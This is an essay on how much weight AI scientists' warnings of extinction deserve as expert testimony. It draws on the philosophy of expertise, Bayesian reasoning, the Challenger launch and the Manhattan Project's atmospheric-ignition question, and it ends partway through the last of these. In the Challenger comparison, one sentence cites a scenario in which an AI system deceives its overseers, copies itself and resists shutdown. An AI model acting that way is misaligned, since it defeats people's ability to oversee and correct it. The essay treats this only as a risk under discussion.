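# Should AI Scientists' Warnings of Existential Risk Count as Expert Testimony?

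## The argument from expert warnings and how expertise is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Many of the scientists who develop AI, in universities and in companies, warn that AGI could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Some also state a probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster, informally called p(doom). People who give a p(doom) differ on which outcomes they include and over what period.

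Most people cannot check these warnings themselves, so they have to decide how far to rely on the people who give them. This is the ordinary problem of expert testimony, meaning a statement that others have reason to believe because the speaker has relevant knowledge they lack. (Courts apply their own tests before they admit it.) The case for relying on the AI scientists has four steps.

1. AI scientists know the technology better than anyone else does.
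2. Many of them say that it may cause human extinction.
3. Laypeople should give weight to the judgment of those who know a subject best.
4. So laypeople should take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) gave the argument its best-known form in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* by asking readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison wildly misleading because flight safety is based on well-understood physics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse have no such support.

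There is good evidence for the second premise if "many" means a large number. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). It is less clear whether "many" also means a large share of the field. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes findings very different from the headlines.

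A larger difficulty with the first premise is that knowing a technology best does not necessarily make someone best placed to judge whether it will end humanity. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, included an argument from expert opinion in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Its version starts from the more ambitious premise that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. The median members of these groups frequently put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at something like 0.4% to 5%. The same page includes the objection that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that AI Impacts knows of none with demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years away.

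### Five kinds of claim

A warning about AI usually bundles together several claims that call for different knowledge. It helps to take them apart.

1. Some claims concern how present systems work. An example from AI Impacts is that developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them toward desired behavior, and so do not understand the mechanisms the systems end up using.
2. Others concern whether known methods can keep such systems under control. A scientist might say, for instance, that no existing technique ensures that a highly capable system will pursue goals compatible with human welfare.
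3. A third group concerns what future systems will be able to do and when, such as the claim that AI will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
4. Then there is the probability of catastrophe. Harari and colleagues reported that half the respondents to a 2022 survey of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more.
5. Finally, there are claims about what policy should follow. The statement that Roose reported belongs here, since its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority."

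A person can be an expert on how AI systems behave without being an expert on the probability of extinction or on policy. Someone who has spent fifteen years training neural networks can speak with authority about how they behave in training. To estimate the probability of extinction, that person must also judge how fast capabilities will grow, whether control methods will keep up, how companies will behave under competition, what governments will do and whether a badly behaved system could be stopped. Experience training networks helps a good deal with the first two questions but very little with the rest. Recommending a policy also requires estimating the costs of each remedy and deciding how to weigh present benefits against future dangers.

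Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines* that building AI does not make someone an expert even on its future capabilities, the subject that looks closest to AI scientists' daily work. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The work drew on AI, neuroscience, the economics of growth, history and the philosophy of probability, and Karnofsky concluded that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on the question. Relying only on people who build AI would be like asking solar panel manufacturers or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such people know part of the picture, but forecasting is a separate activity from building.

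### Who counts as an expert, and on what

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) draw on their own field's work to distinguish interactional from contributory expertise. A sociologist who sets out to study a group of physicists begins with no expertise in the physics. After long immersion, the sociologist may acquire *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyze what they do. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to add to the science itself. The two can be hard to tell apart in conversation. Collins spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and, according to a review in *American Scientist*, learned to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, though he could neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

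Formal qualifications do not determine who has contributory expertise. The standard example, from the sociologist Brian Wynne, concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land and had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans hold that the farmers were experts in the full sense and that the scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own.

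By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans place scientists with the general public on technical questions outside their own field, whatever their degrees. This is a problem for the argument from expert warnings. AI researchers plainly have contributory expertise on how present systems work. Only some have it on control methods, since many have never worked on control. It is hard even to name the field in which someone would need contributory expertise to judge the probability of extinction.

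Collins and Evans describe an intermediate kind of expertise, which they call *referred expertise*. Managers of large scientific projects often cannot do the work of the specialists they direct, but they manage better because they once did comparable work. An AI scientist who turns to the study of catastrophic risk similarly brings a sense of which technical obstacles tend to be overcome quickly and which laboratory results tend to hold up. That experience deserves some credit, although Collins and Evans introduced the idea to explain good management, which differs from accurate forecasting.

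### When expert judgment can be trusted without proof

Many stated probabilities of doom are closer to considered hunches than to calculations. Psychologists have studied when an experienced person's hunches deserve trust, and the most useful account comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who began on opposite sides. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgments were often superb. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

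A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way meets both conditions, as does a nurse who senses that an infant is falling ill before the tests show it. A stock picker does not, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein found, too, that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with accounts receivable but much poorer at spotting fraud. Both professionals and observers have trouble seeing the limits of such skill, and the professional's confidence is a poor guide to them.

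An AI scientist who changes a training method can often learn fairly soon whether the model improved, and can do this hundreds of times. Scientists cannot learn to predict extinction from AI this way, because nobody has seen a species lose control of its machines even once, and learning the warning signs would take many cases. Nor could forecasters who correctly predicted extinction improve afterwards, since they would be dead. By Kahneman and Klein's test, an AI scientist's intuition that the risk is 10% rather than 1% therefore does not warrant the trust that the same scientist's intuition about a training run does.

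The test applies equally to reassurance, since a scientist whose instinct is that the danger is negligible has had no more practice than one whose instinct is that it is grave. It also applies only to intuition. An engineer can show by calculation that a bridge of a new design would fall, even if no such bridge has ever been built. Similarly, when AI scientists give reasons for their warnings, listeners and other specialists can examine those reasons, and the absence of past extinctions does not undermine a sound argument.

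Some philosophers would go further and reject the third premise. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi holds that expert judgments made under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This seems too sweeping. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, list astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. One can fairly take from Mizrahi that being called an expert does not guarantee good judgment, least of all on uncertain, long-range questions.

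### What an outsider can check

A layperson cannot rerun an AI scientist's experiments, but can look for signs of reliability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who faces two specialists with opposite views, and listed five sources of evidence for choosing between them:

- the arguments each gives for their own view and against the other's;
- agreement from additional experts;
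- appraisals of the two by third parties, including formal credentials;
- evidence of interests and biases;
- past track records.

Arguments can help even a listener who cannot fully follow them. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But the listener can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first side knows more. Smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce it.

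Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because they show that established members of a field found the candidate competent in its methods and basic facts. A prize for work on neural networks therefore reflects the judgment of other neural network specialists, and it is little evidence that the holder is good at estimating the chance of human extinction.

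To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, and those with drug-company sponsors only 5%. Such a gap can appear without anyone lying. It is harder to tell how interests affect AI scientists' warnings. A scientist who holds shares in an AI company stands to lose money if public alarm brings tight regulation, which makes a warning from that scientist more credible. But talk of world-changing power can attract investors, and talk of danger can attract research grants. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to improve its funding, and that outsiders have trouble detecting this bias because every expert they consult may share it.

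Track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence, in Goldman's view, but checking whether an expert was right seems to require the expert's own knowledge, which a novice lacks. Goldman answers that novices can eventually check some statements that only specialists can assess at first. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can recognize.

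A prediction of extinction can never be checked in this way. If it comes true, nobody will be left to check it. If humanity survives, that doesn't prove a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance wrong, because the same forecast gave survival a 90% chance. Any track record AI scientists have must therefore come from related predictions, mainly about what AI would be able to do by a given date. A good record on those predictions is a reason to listen to them about future capabilities, but how much it supports their forecasts of catastrophe is open to dispute.

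Goldman also distinguishes between primary and secondary questions in a field, which bears on the first premise. Primary questions are the ones researchers want to answer. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers think of them. An expert ordinarily knows about both, but many AI scientists may lack even the secondary knowledge on existential risk. In *Facing AI Extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), an AI researcher with ten years in the field reported that colleagues were often ignorant of the arguments for the risk. The researcher attributed this to several cycles of hype, after which most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. This is one person's impression and therefore weak evidence. If it is right, it weakens the dismissals more than the warnings, because scientists who don't know the arguments are poorly placed to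 reject them.

Goldman called his own conclusions mixed, and later critics are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that laypeople have little chance of settling a technical dispute themselves, and also doubts that they can reliably settle it by assessing the disputants.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose the listener has done this checking as well as possible. There is a standard way to turn the result into a change of belief, and Goldman uses it too. Let D be the hypothesis that the danger is real and W the fact that the scientists warn of it. The strength of the warning as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

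P(W if D is true) ÷ P(W if D is false)

This ratio is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The listener should multiply their prior odds on D by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that the scientists would warn with a probability of 50% if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. A warning is then five times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such situations, 100 contain a real danger, and 50 of those produce a warning. The other 9,900 contain no real danger, but 990 of them produce a warning anyway. So 50 of the 1,040 warnings are true, or about 5%.

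So a warning can deserve serious attention and still probably be a false alarm. Someone who suspects that scientists often warn for other reasons, such as fashion, self-importance or a wish for funding, will raise the 10% figure. If they raise it to 25%, the ratio falls to 2 and they end at about 2%. If warnings are equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the warning changes nothing, however eminent the people who give it. The listener's starting probability matters as much, and testimony of this kind cannot supply it. A listener who began at 10% and accepts the ratio of 5 ends at about 36%.

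A scientist's silence is also evidence if the scientist has considered the question. With the original figures, such a scientist would stay silent 50% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not, so silence should lower the listener's probability of danger from 1% to about 0.6%. Anyone who counts the scientists who warn therefore has to count those who do not. A second warning adds to the first only if the second scientist would have been less likely to agree with a false alarm than with a true one.

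A scientist who gives a p(doom) of 10% is not predicting extinction, so "the danger is real" needs a definition before anyone can assign the ratio. It might mean that AI will cause extinction, or that building AGI with present methods would carry a substantial chance of it. The same warning could be strong evidence for the second meaning but weak evidence for the first.

### Weight and deference

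In the worked example, the listener gave weight to both the testimony and their own starting point. A more deferential listener would disregard their starting point, so if the scientists put the risk at 10%, this listener would believe 10%.

Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, surveys the philosophical dispute over how far laypeople should defer to experts. Hardly anyone denies that genuine experts deserve significant weight. Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann defend what Worsnip calls the strong view, that people who lack expertise on a matter and can identify those who have it should set their own judgment aside entirely and believe the experts. They argue that laypeople assess technical evidence badly and overrate their own assessments, so giving their own opinion even a little weight will usually make the result worse. Jennifer Lackey objects that the strong view would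 oblige people to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection has force when the claim comes from a lone expert, but much less when experts nearly all agree, since scientific truths can be very strange.

The strong view therefore depends on there being identifiable experts who broadly agree. Listeners can often find such experts on how present AI systems work, but for the probability of extinction, the first difficulty is identifying who the experts are. Worsnip distinguishes people who have the public status of experts from people with a reliable record of being right. Status is easy to see but does not guarantee reliability, which is hard for outsiders to establish. AI scientists have the status, but nobody has a reliable record of being right about extinction.

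The choice of experts can also decide the answer in advance. In a 2018 public discussion with Habryka, Gregory Lewis argued that a person should adopt the idealized consensus of the relevant experts and give their own impression virtually no weight. Yet Lewis conceded that one can easily select experts to get a desired answer. On whether God exists, philosophers in general lean toward atheism, while philosophers of religion lean toward belief, perhaps because believers are drawn to the subject. The same worry applies to specialists in AI risk, who have studied the question most but may have entered the field because they were already alarmed.

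Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgment when experts disagree widely, reasoning that a question too hard for the experts is too hard for everyone else. But suspending judgment about a danger is different from treating the risk as zero, and governments and voters still have to act in the meantime. Karnofsky adds that insisting on a mature consensus first could mean waiting decades for a field of experts to form, by which time the warning may be of no use. The argument from expert warnings does not depend on the strong view. Its third premise is only that the warnings deserve some weight, and how much they deserve can vary with the kind of claim.

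Expert testimony should carry the least weight on policy. Worsnip notes that a climate scientist has no special expertise on what the living owe to future generations, and that an epidemiologist has none on how to balance the risk of infection against a child's lost schooling. Scientists who claim authority on such questions commit what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. An AI scientist who says that a control method failed in testing is speaking within the field. But whether governments should therefore halt development also depends on what would be lost, who would bear the loss and how much risk is acceptable, and on those questions the scientist speaks as an ordinary citizen.

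## Engineers who warned about their own machine: the Challenger launch of 1986

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch because they feared that cold would stop a rubber seal from working. Their superiors overruled them, and the engineers turned out to be right. The case closely resembles that of the airplane whose builders say it may crash.

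The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, took testimony from both sides of the argument. That testimony lets us compare what the engineers knew with what AI scientists know about AGI.

### A seal with a history

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick, a primary and a backup, sealed each of these "field joints," and putty shielded the rings from burning gas. At ignition, the rising pressure had to push the primary ring into the gap between the cases within a fraction of a second.

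Thiokol discovered a flaw in this design in a 1977 test. Pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, which the designers had expected to close. The first ring had to seal a gap that was growing, and the second could lose contact with the metal. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol disagreed, and the design stayed. In 1982 NASA formally classed the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

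After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring. The Presidential Commission found that as more damage appeared on later flights, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. The most worrying case came in January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the second ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, saw that the grease between the rings had turned as black as coal.

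Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. That July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a field joint might well fail and that people would die if it did.

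Few people at Thiokol pressed the point as hard as Boisjoly. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while work on the seals continued. In December Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, asked NASA to close its formal tracking of the problem, even though a full solution was still going to take some time. Seven weeks later he was among those arguing against the launch.

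### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. That evening they put their case to NASA in a teleconference between Utah, Alabama and Florida. Lund presented their recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, since no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

Boisjoly explained that cold makes rubber hard, so getting it to fill a gap is like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed late, the gap might already be too wide for the second to help. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness."

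Someone on the line then pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which cast doubt on cold as the cause. Boisjoly had inspected the hardware from both flights and answered that the leak on the cold one was much worse, but he had no further data. NASA officials later explained that they had not accepted the advice because the data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

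George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said such a limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had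 reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch never heard that the engineers had objected.

By morning the air had warmed only to 36°F, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Hot gas escaped through that joint at or soon after ignition and eventually breached the shuttle's main fuel tank. After the accident, investigators for the Presidential Commission tested O-rings with a gap as narrow as Challenger's and could not get them to seal at 25°F. The rings did not seal consistently without leaking until 55°F, very close to the limit the engineers had proposed.

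### How large was the risk?

NASA and Thiokol already had the data to answer Mulloy and Hardy, but nobody had analyzed it properly. On the night of the teleconference, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and those were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. When the commission included every launch, a pattern appeared:

| O-ring temperature | Launches | Launches with damaged field-joint O-rings |
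|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coolest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. A leak test that tended to blow holes in the putty could explain part of the pattern, because NASA had raised the test's pressure before all four launches. But even among the 15 launches after that change, six of which had damage, the chance would be only about 1 in 90.

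In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked out what these records implied for Challenger. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity, on 23 earlier launches, leaving out one flight whose boosters had sunk at sea. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the launch temperature they used, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. These figures are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data, but the evidence that temperature mattered was strong. In 1988 a National Academies committee had already used the same O-rings as a worked example of how to analyze trends and estimate risk.

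So the engineers were warning of a risk about as large as the one in the airplane analogy, but they gave no number. They were right about the mechanism of failure and right that cold would make it more likely. They couldn't prove that the seals would fail in the cold, because most did not. Five of Challenger's six field joints held. By the statisticians' estimate, the launch had nearly a seven-in-eight chance of avoiding this disaster, and if it had, the engineers would have looked like alarmists.

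Engineers and managers also disagreed about the risk of the shuttle as a whole. Richard Feynman, a physicist and member of the commission, described the gap in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

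Feynman checked these estimates against the history of similar machines. Out of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might bring the rate down to 1 in 50, and special care might get it just below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Each shuttle needed two such rockets, which doubled the risk of a rocket failure.

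NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers were much nearer the truth than the managers, and even they may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* recalculated the risk at different stages of the program, using what the agency had learned in 30 years of flying. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Orr's (2015) analysis of errors in the shuttle's flight software.

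However, the people who build a machine do not always judge its risks best. Feynman reported three estimates by engineers of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, gave the lowest, 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

One famous case cannot show how often such warnings are right. People remember the Thiokol engineers because the shuttle was lost. To judge how much weight engineers' warnings deserve, one would also have to count the times when engineers objected, managers went ahead and nothing went wrong.

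### Comparing AI with an airplane

In the original analogy, from March 2023, half the engineers who built a plane see a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. Harari and colleagues took both figures from a survey of AI researchers and said AI companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives a 2026 version of the analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. This version fits AGI better because the danger lies in aircraft that nobody has built yet. It is also less frightening, since a passenger could believe the warning and still board today's flight.

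Boeing had come up in the Challenger hearings too. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Kutyna's version includes no probability. His point was that people who face a danger, or have to decide about it, should hear that the engineers are worried.

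Accepting the versions that give a probability requires more trust, and how much is justified depends on what the engineers base the probability on. There are five things to compare.

Thiokol's engineers were warning about a finished design, and they could point to the joint on a drawing and give its dimensions to a thousandth of an inch. AGI has no settled design. It might be a larger version of today's language models, a combination of those models with other methods, or something nobody has tried. A warning about AGI therefore covers many possible machines, some of which may be much safer than others.

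Thiokol had fired full-size motors on the ground and tested O-rings at several temperatures. AI developers also have many test results, but only for existing systems. Laboratory staff working on a particular model are the closest counterparts of the Thiokol engineers, and their results are some evidence about AGI if AGI turns out to work similarly. This kind of inference is risky even with rockets. The commission cautioned that its own small-scale tests did not faithfully reproduce what happened in a full-size joint.

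The shuttle had flown 24 times, and engineers had examined the boosters after nearly every flight. AGI has no operating record. Present AI systems have one, but Feynman explained how a record of success can mislead. NASA treated each safe return with damaged O-rings as evidence that the damage was acceptable, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The shuttle's design at least stayed much the same from one flight to the next, while AI developers keep making their systems more capable. The good behavior of today's models is therefore weak evidence that a far more capable one would be safe.

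**A known failure mechanism.** The engineers could explain each step by which cold might lead to disaster, and had measured one of the most important. AI scientists also describe how things could go wrong. In one scenario listed by Axios, an AI system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Other specialists can examine the steps in such a scenario, and developers can look for some of them in current models. But nobody has measured how the chance of losing control depends on a system's capability, the way Thiokol measured how an O-ring's response depends on temperature. The engineers' warning was sound even though their understanding was also incomplete, since the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

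A **reference class** is a group of similar past cases whose failure rate provides a starting estimate, such as the 2,900 rocket flights Feynman cited. It is hard to choose one for AGI. One candidate is new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low risk. Another is encounters between one species and a much more capable one, which have often ended badly for the weaker species. A scientist does not learn which comparison to use by working with neural networks.

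Several of these differences arise because AI developers train their systems. A rocket engineer shapes each part to do a particular job, whereas an AI developer chooses the general structure of a neural network, the material to train it on and a way of scoring its output. A program then sets the billions of numbers inside the network by adjusting them a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. Nobody can reliably work out from these numbers how the system will act in a new situation, so the developers have to find out by experiment.

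Feynman criticized the shuttle's main engines for a milder version of this problem. Engineers usually test the materials first, then the components and finally the whole engine, so they understand each part before they depend on it. The shuttle engine's builders designed it and put it together all at once, which made faults harder to find and more expensive to fix. Feynman concluded that nobody could be confident in the engine without understanding it in detail. AI developers have even less evidence to rely on, because a neural network has no separately designed parts to test beforehand.

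### Who has to prove what

On these five points, Giansiracusa's objection to the analogy largely holds, since an aircraft engineer's 10% estimate would have data and physics behind it that an AI scientist's lacks. But a defender of the analogy can reply that a passenger needs some assurance that a plane will fly safely before boarding, and can refuse to board without proof that it will crash. It is alarming if the builders cannot give that assurance. On this view, AI scientists' limited understanding of their systems makes the situation more worrying.

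The Challenger case supports this reply. Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to satisfy Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. On the night of January 27, the burden of proof switched. Lund told the commission that Thiokol's managers had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and that they gave in when they couldn't. He didn't notice the switch until several days later. Lund had originally objected that nobody knew how far below 53°F the seals would keep working, which under the usual rule would have been reason enough to wait.

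In a later article, *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly defined risk as the degree to which a product is exposed to failure. An engineer can often tell that this exposure has increased without being able to give the probability of failure. By demanding a number, NASA set aside the most reliable part of the engineers' knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Whether any known method can keep a highly capable system under control is a technical question, and specialists in control methods are the right people to ask. If they answer that they know of no such method, they are giving expert testimony, just as Lund was when he said that nobody knew how cold was too cold. The Axios version of the analogy includes a similar statement, that Boeing doesn't know how to make the aircraft safe, which would be a serious warning even without the one-in-ten figure.

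Engineers' expertise alone cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. NASA already required contractors to certify that their equipment was ready. Harari and colleagues want something similar for AI, and point out that drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without safety checks. That may well be good policy, but nobody can show that a new machine is perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much delay to accept. For Challenger the delay could have been short, since Thiokol's first suggestion that day was to wait until noon or the afternoon. The engineers could also name a condition for ending the wait, a temperature of 53°F, while AI scientists cannot yet name a similar condition that would make it reasonable to go ahead.

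The reply also doesn't support any particular probability of disaster. It can be true that nobody has shown a system to be safe whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2. In January 1985 the shuttle launched with colder O-rings than on any earlier flight, and the crew returned safely. The O-rings were colder still when Challenger launched a year later, and its crew died. Before each launch an engineer could truthfully have said that NASA was going beyond its experience, but the risks were probably very different.

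An admission that nobody knows how to make AGI safe is therefore a good reason for caution, which might mean more testing, a delay or at least telling the people who would be affected. A claim that the risk is 10% needs separate evidence. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley could put a number on the Thiokol engineers' fears because they had data from 23 earlier launches, but there are no earlier AGI launches to draw on.

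## Physicists who assessed a weapon not yet built: atmospheric ignition, 1942 to 1946

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody had built such a bomb, and the disaster he had in mind would have killed almost everyone on Earth. This case resembles AGI more closely than Challenger does, because the Thiokol engineers had 24 earlier flights to study and feared for a single crew.

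### Teller's question

Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition at a meeting in Berkeley, California, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered theoretical physicists to think about how a bomb would work. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, stress how speculative the idea of a bomb still was. In February 1942 the most advanced method of enriching uranium had produced three samples of 75 micrograms each, and a bomb would need kilograms.

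A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, which requires enormous temperatures. Teller was already wondering whether a fission bomb could supply enough heat to set off a larger fusion weapon. A bomb hot enough to do that might also fuse the nitrogen in the surrounding air. Each fusion would release heat that could start others, and the reaction might spread around the world.

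Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. By Compton's later account, the two agreed that only further experiments could rule out the danger (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, worked on the problem. He concluded that nitrogen nuclei were incredibly unlikely to get close enough to fuse, because their positive charges repel each other strongly. Bethe told the science writer John Horgan in 1991 that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his conclusion (Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

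Bethe remembered the idea as "absolute nonsense." The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a note added to Horgan's article, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down how much it had worried people in 1945. The worry had some basis, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, the first atomic test, than it would be with a fusion bomb, since the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Before Trinity, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

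### The calculation in LA-602

In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. They applied similar reasoning to a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere, comparing the two rates at different temperatures.

The three physicists began with the energy gained from fusion. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and a fast-moving helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody knew how often this would happen, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the energy gained by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they touched and that every reaction would release the full amount.

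The physicists then calculated how fast the heated air would lose energy. The particles produced by fusion share their energy with nearby nuclei and electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. At every temperature the physicists considered, the air lost energy faster than fusion could supply it.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. When it is above 1, the burning dies out. The ratio worried them because it shrank as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, a smaller margin than an ordinary bridge has. But a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air, about 57 meters in radius, to the dangerous temperature would have taken on the order of a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.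 In a fireball that large, the escaping X-rays would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy, through an effect Compton had discovered.

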